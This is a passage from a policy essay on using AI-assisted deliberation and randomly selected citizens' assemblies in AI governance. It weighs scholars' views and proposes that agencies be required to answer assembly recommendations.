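Weinberg is fairly hopeful about AI-assisted deliberation, as are Enríquez and colleagues, but they worry about different obstacles. Weinberg thinks the tools already exist but governments lack the staff, purchasing rules and legal powers to use them well. Enríquez and colleagues say parts of the technology have worked in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably across real deployments. They want developers to judge these systems by the quality of deliberation, because users may prefer a system that agrees with them to one that usefully challenges them.

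The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali propose a stricter limit in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024). They would keep language models well clear of formal democratic decisions but use them to help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account. They argue that people with conflicting interests settle disputes through fair and transparent procedures, and that an AI summary nobody can fully inspect could replace part of such a procedure. On this view, a chatbot could explain a draft AI rule to citizens, but it should not turn their responses into the official verdict.

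Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, doubts that most AI platforms support deliberation and calls them improved surveys. That description seems fair when thousands of people submit comments and software sorts them. Weinberg reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. This probably helped officials understand residents, but it did not require the residents to answer one another.

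In *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Han (2025) object to the focus on lotteries and deliberation. Following Dewey, they argue that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and organise to solve it. Parties, unions and churches keep people together after a defeat because members expect another chance to win, whereas a mini-public captures opinion at one moment and then disbands.

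One example is the US algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate about it, but patients and donors' families gained a place. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most participants could accept. They came to the debate with strong interests and had to keep dealing with one another.

Colorado's experience supports Farrell and Han's point about power, since the organised groups negotiated the new law while the randomly chosen citizens only discussed the old one. In the campaigns against data centres, people also organised around a shared problem. But ten years is a long time in AI policy, and lasting organisations often represent people with money or spare time. A lottery can give a place to a night-shift worker whom no group represents, though she still needs a union, a party or a newspaper to object publicly if the government ignores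 her.

### Where governments could attach one

A mini-public could be attached to all four governance pathways, though it would repair something different in each:

| Pathway | Possible role for a mini-public | What it could repair | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Judge the main trade-offs in a draft rule | Give officials a view of public judgment that fake letters can't distort | Supply legal powers the agency lacks |
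| Courts | Review a settlement that affects millions before a judge approves it | Give a hearing to people outside the case | Decide who is legally liable |
| International bodies | Report to the UN's Global Dialogue | Include people whose governments rarely consult them | Make states comply |
| Companies | Review major changes to a safety framework | Put questions the company would rather avoid | Stop a release, unless a law gives it that power |

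Agencies are probably the best fit for these trials. They already publish drafts and answer comments, and many of their decisions combine a technical question with one about values. For example, engineers can estimate how often a filter will block harmless requests, and citizens can say how much of that they would accept for a given reduction in risk.

The most ambitious proposals are international. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. A large international assembly is feasible, since Stanford has already brought together more than 6,300 people from 32 countries for a forum on bullying in virtual reality, according to Stanford CDDRL's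 *Navigating the Future of AI*. It would be harder to hold an honest lottery for members in a country where people are afraid to say what they think.

In any of these roles, the institution should have to respond to the assembly. A law could give an agency 90 days to accept each recommendation or publish written reasons for rejecting it, and let assembly members reconvene to assess the response. The agency would keep the final decision, but journalists and courts could examine its reasons. Without such a duty, an agency could ignore the recommendations of even an excellent assembly without explanation.
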